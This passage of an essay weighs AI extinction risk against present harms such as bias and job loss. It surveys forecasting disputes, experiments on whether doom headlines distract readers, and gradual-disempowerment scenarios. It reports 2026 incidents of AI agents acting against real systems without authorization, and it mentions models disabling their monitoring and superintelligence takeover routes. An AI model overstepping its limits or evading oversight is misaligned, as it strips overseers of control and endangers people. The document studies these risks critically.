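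The appeal to justice is stronger as an argument about duties. A hospital that poisons a patient can't refuse to treat him on the ground that vaccines would save more lives per dollar. Likewise, a police force that uses a biased tool has to fix it or stop using it, however much good the money would do elsewhere. But that duty falls on the police, and it doesn't determine how a finance ministry should spend money that it owes to nobody in particular.

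People who fear extinction can appeal to justice too. In his resignation post, quoted by Prospect, Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". If he is right about the danger, a few thousand people are imposing it on 8.3 billion others, most of whom never agreed to it and will receive little of the profit.

### How would it happen?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in September 2026 that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Otherwise, she said, they resemble religious arguments. In the report that quoted her, Scripps News also asked people who expect extinction how software could kill everyone.

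Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagined a superintelligent system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares thought it might use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, answered that a design is far from enough, since making a pathogen involves many delicate steps, any of which can fail. He added that laws and controls on supplies already keep chemical weapons rare. Soares also worried about robots that build more robots, which don't exist yet. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear weapons facilities have no connection to the public internet.

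Soares thinks these details don't matter, because a system far more intelligent than people would find methods they can't foresee. Similarly, a beginner playing against a chess program can't say which move will beat him, but he is right to expect to lose. Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving" and considers it acceptable in a debate but no basis for a law.

The chess comparison has two weaknesses. The beginner expects to lose because chess programs have already beaten thousands of people, and there is no such record for superintelligence. A chess program also needs no information from the physical world. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only from observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that AI models keep getting more intelligent and will eventually overtake people.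 That is a reason to expect superintelligence, but it doesn't by itself show that such a system could do without slow experiments.

### Can such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk at all. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, so it has to be able to say where its probability came from. They consider three possible origins:

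- Past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction from AI has no similar cases. Researchers have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither tells us whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.
- A theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency changes with size. Nobody has an equivalent model for AI.
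- Personal judgment. This leaves guesses, and the guesses vary enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put extinction at 12% or more, at least a hundred times the figure that marked off the lowest quarter of superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's good record is little reason to trust her estimates of rare events. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%. If it doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, although her estimate was 10,000 times too high. Ordinary errors in her other forecasts will affect her score far more.

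Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. The better forecaster would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. With a logarithmic score, she would still need roughly a hundred million. That score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does well to choose the high end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection raises the estimates further, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research.

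One reply is that low estimates are uncertain too. If the safety leaders' 25% is a guess, so is the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a government still has to decide what to do. Suppose it considers a rule that would cost $1 billion and that it expects to halve the risk of extinction. At $7 million per life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $2.3 quadrillion. On cost-benefit grounds, the government should therefore reject the rule only if it puts the risk below roughly one in a million, so its decision implies a judgment about the risk even if it never states a probability.

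Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that "halve" is another guess, and that some rules might raise the risk. They have a strong case against anyone who cites 10% as if it were a finding. But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is small, so their argument doesn't support ranking extinction last.

### Is loss of control still speculative?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted against real computer systems without authorization. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three such incidents at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss-of-control risk.

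This partly meets Khlaaf's demand for a test. Safety researchers had long predicted that capable AI systems would overstep the limits people set for them, and this prediction could have turned out wrong but didn't. Loss of control, at least in its milder forms, is now hard to dismiss as purely speculative.

The incidents might raise a careful person's estimate, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a reader had put Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control (ability, harmful tendency and access) at 10%, 30% and 50%, which multiply to 1.5%. If the incidents persuade her that the tendency is 90% likely, her figure triples to 4.5%. But that is an estimate for loss of control, and she would need further steps to estimate the chance that everyone dies.

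80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, goes too far when it concludes in *'Warning shots' for AI* that once-theoretical arguments "are now being borne out by reality". The incidents support the arguments about how AI agents behave, but they do not show that people would be unable to stop such agents. The charity itself notes that the incidents caused no significant damage. Soares was more careful when he said, in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on".

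Others deny any such trajectory. Rao describes a dispute between people who see the July incident as the beginning of a machine civilization and security specialists who see an ordinary failure of precautions. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Yascha Mounk asked Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, about the incident, and Kaplan still put extinction by AI in the same class as an alien landing. But AI, unlike aliens, has already misbehaved on a small scale. The incidents are a precursor of what safety researchers fear, but nobody has yet shown how they could lead to extinction.

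### Who gains from the warnings?

*Nature*'s editors argued in June 2023 that doomsday talk suits technology firms. In 2024, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies, including longtermism, which they say have roots in eugenics. In their view, developers talk about safety and the benefit of humanity to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalized people and concentrate power. They want researchers to build tools for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test whether such a tool is safe.

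Among other uses, the warnings could serve a company as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. A writer in *Prospect* adds that boosters and doomers both proclaim AI's "awesome power", while broadcasters treat critics as mere skeptics.

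The other way is regulation. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, in The New Indian Express, applies the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants an antitrust waiver so that leading AI companies can agree to limit the pace of progress. The waiver might make AI safer, but it would also let a few large firms coordinate in ways that competition law normally forbids. Expensive safety audits could have a similar effect, because Anthropic can afford them but a start-up may not be able to.

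President Trump, who called fear of AI a "hoax", asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The question is fair, although Amodei's critics think the rules he wants would do the opposite of bankrupting them. The question applies better to Yudkowsky's proposed ban, which would cover the product that the leading companies are racing to build.

Some people gave up good jobs to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They may be wrong, but they probably weren't trying to sell AI.

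Companies also have an interest in dismissing the danger. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president were among the backers of a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict AI laws. If warnings of extinction reliably led to rules that suited the industry, these opponents would have had less reason to fight regulation.

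An executive's stake in the outcome is a good reason to discount his testimony, whether he calls AI dangerous or safe, but it has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. His stake matters more when governments write the rules, because a law against a real danger can still benefit the firms that helped draft it.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer the most developed alternative to the fear of superintelligence. By "normal" they mean that people should expect AI to change society as powerful general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet have, with people and institutions shaping the result.

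In his keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan divided the process into four stages. Researchers improve what models can do, companies turn models into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organizations and laws adapt. The last stage takes decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric generators. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever it was needed, and to rearrange factories, training and labor law accordingly.

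A rapid rise in AI's abilities doesn't necessarily speed up that last stage. Narayanan's team found that models' accuracy had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. A company can't safely leave a task to an agent that fails unpredictably three times in ten. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

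Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does its good and harm when people deploy it, which gives people many chances to intervene and makes a sudden takeover less likely. This view directs attention to how employers, hospitals and police forces use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite put present harms first, though, as they now write mainly about the medium term. They also stress how badly people predict AI's social effects. For example, few people expected chatbots to feed users' delusions, and the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI has not happened.

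Some who would put present harms first distrust prediction, so they prefer resilience, which means strengthening society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. The alternative is nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build or use dangerous AI. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whichever model the attackers used, while a ban on releasing one model protects the hospital only until somebody else builds a similar one.

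In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set out the drawbacks of restricting AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay. Nuclear nonproliferation has required treaties, inspectors and sometimes military force, and it works as well as it does because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that rival states can match the best models within months. Restrictions also burden companies and ordinary users to stop a few criminals. But they think testing models before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare.

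The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, accepts their account of jobs but not of safety. He argues that AI develops abilities that even its makers don't anticipate, so governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. He is right to treat jobs and safety differently, because a bank needs years to reorganize itself around AI, while a criminal doesn't have to reorganize anything. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, so their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

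Self-improving AI is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, treats it as a central point of disagreement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They admitted in a footnote, though, that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived. In his 2026 keynote Narayanan said their framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by self-improvement. He still argued that self-improvement wouldn't automatically produce superintelligence, and pointed out that a new medical treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever its inventor. Clinical trials are a good reason to expect cures to come slowly, but an AI system could harm people without going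 through one.

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that by November 2026 even Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning that people might lose control of self-improving AI. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is more skeptical. He grants that AI now improves parts of its own machinery, but sees nothing close to a process that could keep going without people.

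Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that keeping AI under control, even if its goals are not aligned with ours, "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The 2026 incidents cast doubt on that. If the security specialists are right that ordinary precautions would have prevented the incidents, control may well be easy in principle, but two of the leading companies still failed to maintain it. Failures of that size leave time to learn and recover, as resilience requires, but extinction would not. A government that relies on resilience alone is therefore betting that no failure will cause extinction.

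## Do extinction risk and present harms compete?

Many people who put present harms first also think that talk of extinction makes those harms worse by drawing attention away from them. *Nature*'s editors made this claim, called the distraction hypothesis, in 2023. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords similarly called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The hypothesis is about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it.

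Two dangers can compete for public attention, money, researchers or laws. They compete much less if one helps to cause the other, because work on the cause also reduces the effect.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 from the United States.

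In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely each harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

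The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A low adjusted *P*-value, which is corrected for the number of tests, means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
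| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, and most ratings of present harms rose slightly as well. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The third experiment did not reproduce this drop, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement about present harms instead of one chosen at random. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval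 of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so the headlines may still lower the perceived impact of present harms a little.

The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

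The experiments also don't test much of what critics fear. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, and months of coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also measured opinions. A person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a legislature has to divide a fixed budget. Suppose a voter's concern about extinction rises from 4 to 6 out of 10 and her concern about bias stays at 8. Hoes and Gilardi would find no distraction. But if legislators split $120 million in proportion to her concern, the share for bias falls from $80 million to about $69 million.

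Few readers regularly see headlines about extinction anyway. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage of AI's risks in 27 countries into six categories. Societal risks came first, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. That count predates the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed the order.

### Money, laws and research

The evidence on resources is weaker because nobody can run an experiment that tells only half of the world's foundations about extinction risk and then compares the two halves' grants. In late 2023, a writer in AI governance looked for signs that that spring's warnings about extinction had set back people working on present harms. The writer admitted being closer to the existential-risk camp, which is a reason to check the figures for omissions.

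Grants for work on present harms had grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased AI. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose by about two-thirds. That November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

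These are only a few grants from a few donors. Foundations can take months to decide, so some of the decisions may predate the warnings. The grants might also have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, since interest in AI was rising generally after ChatGPT's release.

The same writer analyzed Google searches for 14 people, organizations and topics connected with present harms, adjusting for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender tended to rise too. Searches for copyright and for "AI ethics" tended to fall, and the other ten showed no clear effect. The writer conceded that the adjustment can't remove every other influence. For example, a copyright lawsuit could increase searches for copyright in a week when interest in existential risk happened to be low.

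Policymakers also considered present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference during 2023, though introducing a bill takes little effort.

Arvind Narayanan, who doubts extinction forecasts, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. He thinks the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's policy efforts, though they are generally unwilling to work together. Some people who fear extinction make the reverse complaint, that campaigns against bias have hurt their cause because officials in Washington who dislike those campaigns now distrust the word "safety".

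The best evidence that extinction risk and present harms compete concerns agenda-setting. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The *International AI Safety Report* also dropped its sections on bias and privacy in 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

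The summit's organizers and the report both said that other bodies deal with those harms. The critics' case therefore depends on whether those bodies have enough money and influence to do so.

Research papers show more clearly that AI safety and AI ethics are separate fields than that they compete. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their keywords, 2,874 papers dealt only with safety, 2,959 only with ethics and 609 with both. Neither field has crowded out the other at these conferences. Safety research also covers ordinary faults, such as models that fail on unfamiliar data, so these counts don't measure how many papers are about extinction.

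About 83% of collaborations between authors stayed within one field, compared with roughly 50% if two groups of equal size chose their co-authors at random. But the division between people may be less sharp than this suggests, because Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors with at least two papers as mixed. Ethics researchers may avoid safety researchers because they resent losing funds to them, or because the two groups trained in different subjects.

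### Existential risk without a takeover

Much of the dispute rests on the assumption that existential risk and present harms are separate. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns differed from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that this separation is a mistake, because present harms could build up into an existential catastrophe.

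Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two types of existential risk from AI. In the familiar type, which she calls "decisive", a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing resources, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. "Accumulative" risk builds up from many smaller disruptions. Each one weakens the institutions that help a society recover, until a shock that people could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

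Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, although no AI system planned any of this.

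Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. Covid-19 shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but her hypothesis also requires a shock from which economies and supply chains would not recover, and they recovered from Covid-19.

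She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should look for warning signs and run simulations. Until they do, it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis. Heidy Khlaaf made the same complaint about predictions of a takeover.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a quieter route, on which society keeps running and may even grow richer. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Votes and boycotts help too, but they think this dependence matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The dependence ends if AI can do nearly everything that people do.

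People might then remain comfortable but lose their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Either would be an existential catastrophe if permanent. Both could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so the usual work on making each system follow its instructions would not be enough to prevent them.

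### From lost jobs to lost control

Kulveit and colleagues' account contains a chain that runs through three of the present harms in most rankings:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because rivals that do so have lower costs. Wages, which have made up about 60% of American GDP for a century, shrink as a share of the economy.
2. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. They then have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, and the companies that pay the taxes gain political power.
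3. AI takes over much of the work of police, soldiers and intelligence agencies. A government can watch everyone and stop a protest before it grows, and no longer depends on officers who might refuse an order.
4. Leaders rely on AI to draft laws, run agencies and plan budgets, because countries that insist on human judgment fall behind. Elections continue but change little.
5. People can no longer take back control, in any country.

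The second link has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, barely tax their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The effect isn't automatic. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was already one before it found the oil. Today's democracies would also have their democratic institutions in place if AI companies replaced workers as the main taxpayers.

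The fifth link is the weakest, because it requires people to fail everywhere and permanently. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse, with society moving toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people who lose their work or independence to organize, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely.

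The Luddites are an awkward example for Jedlička, since the machines stayed. He grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, but argues that today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals who can organize better. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance. They think competition would put any country that held back at a disadvantage, and that an automated security force could make protest ineffective.

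A strike works while employers still need the strikers, and an uprising has a chance while soldiers can refuse to shoot. If unemployment provokes a political fight before governments automate their police, people may well win it, but if governments automate their police first, Jedlička's opposition may arrive too late. Nobody knows which order is more likely, and it could differ between countries.

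The fourth link also has a gap. A dictator with automated police is still a human in control, and he has every reason to keep the final say. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition forces people to hand over decisions to AI. This is convincing for share trading, where a slow human loses money within seconds, but less so for a ruler with no serious rivals. However, a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would itself be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, so the chain could end in one even without the fourth link.

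*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that present-day AI might also make other existential dangers worse. For example, a convincing fake video could mislead a government during a nuclear crisis. This would not require a long chain of events, because the crisis would already be dangerous.

### Counting one process twice

If the chain holds, a ranking that lists unemployment, surveillance, concentrated power and loss of control separately is partly comparing stages of one process. Suppose a panel sees a 60% chance that AI causes mass unemployment this century, and a 5% chance that such unemployment would lead to permanent disempowerment. The panel lists unemployment at 60% and disempowerment at 3%, as separate risks. A policy that halved the chance of mass unemployment would also cut the chance of disempowerment by this route to 1.5%, so a minister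 who counted only the jobs saved would undervalue the policy.

She can also make the opposite mistake and count the same loss more than once by adding scores that overlap, as the figures from Saeri and colleagues' panel do. A panelist who had this chain in mind could have put it under power centralization, unemployment or both.

A shared cause also changes the choice of remedy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar route, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would be handling AI's integration into society and making sure that people's basic needs are met. This work would fall more to a labor ministry than to an AI laboratory.

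Even that remedy can backfire. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments support displaced workers by handing out the wealth that AI creates, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The payments would repair the damage in the first link but strengthen the second.

Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications. It is hard to see, for example, how a biased decision on one mortgage would lead to permanent disempowerment. But the applicant has still lost the house, which gives regulators a reason to act whether or not the mistake threatens civilization.

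### Which measures help with both?

Some measures are useful against both present harms and extinction risk. An outside auditor with access to a company's model can test whether the model treats job applicants fairly and whether it disables its own monitoring to reach a goal. Companies can run both kinds of evaluation before they release a model. A law on incident reporting could cover wrong diagnoses by a hospital's AI system as well as AI agents that break out of a test environment. The two kinds of harm would need different tests and experts, but the same right of access and the same reporting office could be used for both.

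Liability is less useful against the largest harms. A company that has to compensate people for fraud or wrongful arrests has a reason to prevent them. But it can't pay out more than it owns, and after extinction nobody could sue. Liability can therefore reduce extinction risk only indirectly, by making companies fix smaller failures that have the same causes.

Other measures reduce one harm but worsen another. When a company publishes a model's weights, universities, small firms and poorer countries can run and adapt the model without asking permission, which weakens the hold of a few large companies. But criminals can also download the model and remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. People who mainly fear concentrated power will therefore want more open models, while those who mainly fear engineered viruses will want fewer. Both groups may also fear extinction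 but disagree about which policy makes it more likely.

Privacy creates a similar conflict. To catch a user who is trying to design a pathogen, a company has to inspect conversations, including those of people asking about their health or their marriage. A government enforcing a worldwide limit on AI training would need to know who owns large numbers of chips and how they use them. Safeguards such as requiring a court order before anyone reads a flagged conversation could limit this monitoring, but it would still do some harm. Surveillance is also one of the harms that accumulate in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

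Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do. She thinks governments can do both. They probably can, but a central authority over advanced AI would hold a lot of power, so it would need outside checks.

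Extinction risk and present harms compete most clearly for staff. An agency with 20 engineers can't assign 15 of them to work on hiring software and another 15 to work on AI agents that escape human control. It could hire more if the legislature pays for them and the engineers don't choose better-paid jobs at companies like OpenAI. Until then, its director has to prioritize among the risks, even if they are closely connected.

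### Attempts to join the two agendas

Proposals to end the split predate the public argument of 2023. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two research communities were working on connected problems and should cooperate. In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme they are.

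Their distinction between extreme and long-term risks helps locate the disagreement. A pandemic that somebody starts next year with the help of an existing model would be extreme but not long-term. A slow loss of democracy might take 50 years and need no superintelligence. Critics mostly reject extinction risk because they think it is unlikely or impossible to estimate, and few reject it merely because it lies in the future. The camps therefore differ mostly about certainty. If they agreed on the probabilities, they would have much less reason to argue about whether one concern distracts from the other.

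Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to connect work on extinction risk with work on present harms by examining what safety researchers publish. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and provoke resistance to safety measures from people who doubt that AI poses an existential risk.

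The reviewers searched two large academic databases for papers that combined AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, for a total of 2,783 candidates. After screening titles and abstracts, then full texts, they kept 383 papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a photograph too blurred for a model to classify. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The smallest group, undesirable behavior, contained the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

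Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that the field should welcome people whatever they think about extinction. They add that they don't want to diminish existential risk as a subject.

The review's method partly determined its result. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, because the word usually refers to handling such data in machine learning. The review also left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where people who fear extinction publish much of their work, and its search ended in November 2023. It shows that a broad field of safety research exists, but it can't show how large a part existential risk plays in the work of companies such as Anthropic.

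Ethics and safety research do overlap in their methods. Roytburg and Miller note that ethics researchers want transparent models so that people can challenge a decision, while safety researchers want to see inside a model to find out what it is planning. Both need tools that show how a model works internally. A researcher can build such a tool without deciding which danger is worse, although her funder might have to decide.

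Few people connect the two fields. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the links between them. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the total, from their data, the share of collaborations within a single field rose from 83% to 91%. They propose joint research programs and shared conferences so that contact between the fields no longer depends on this small group.
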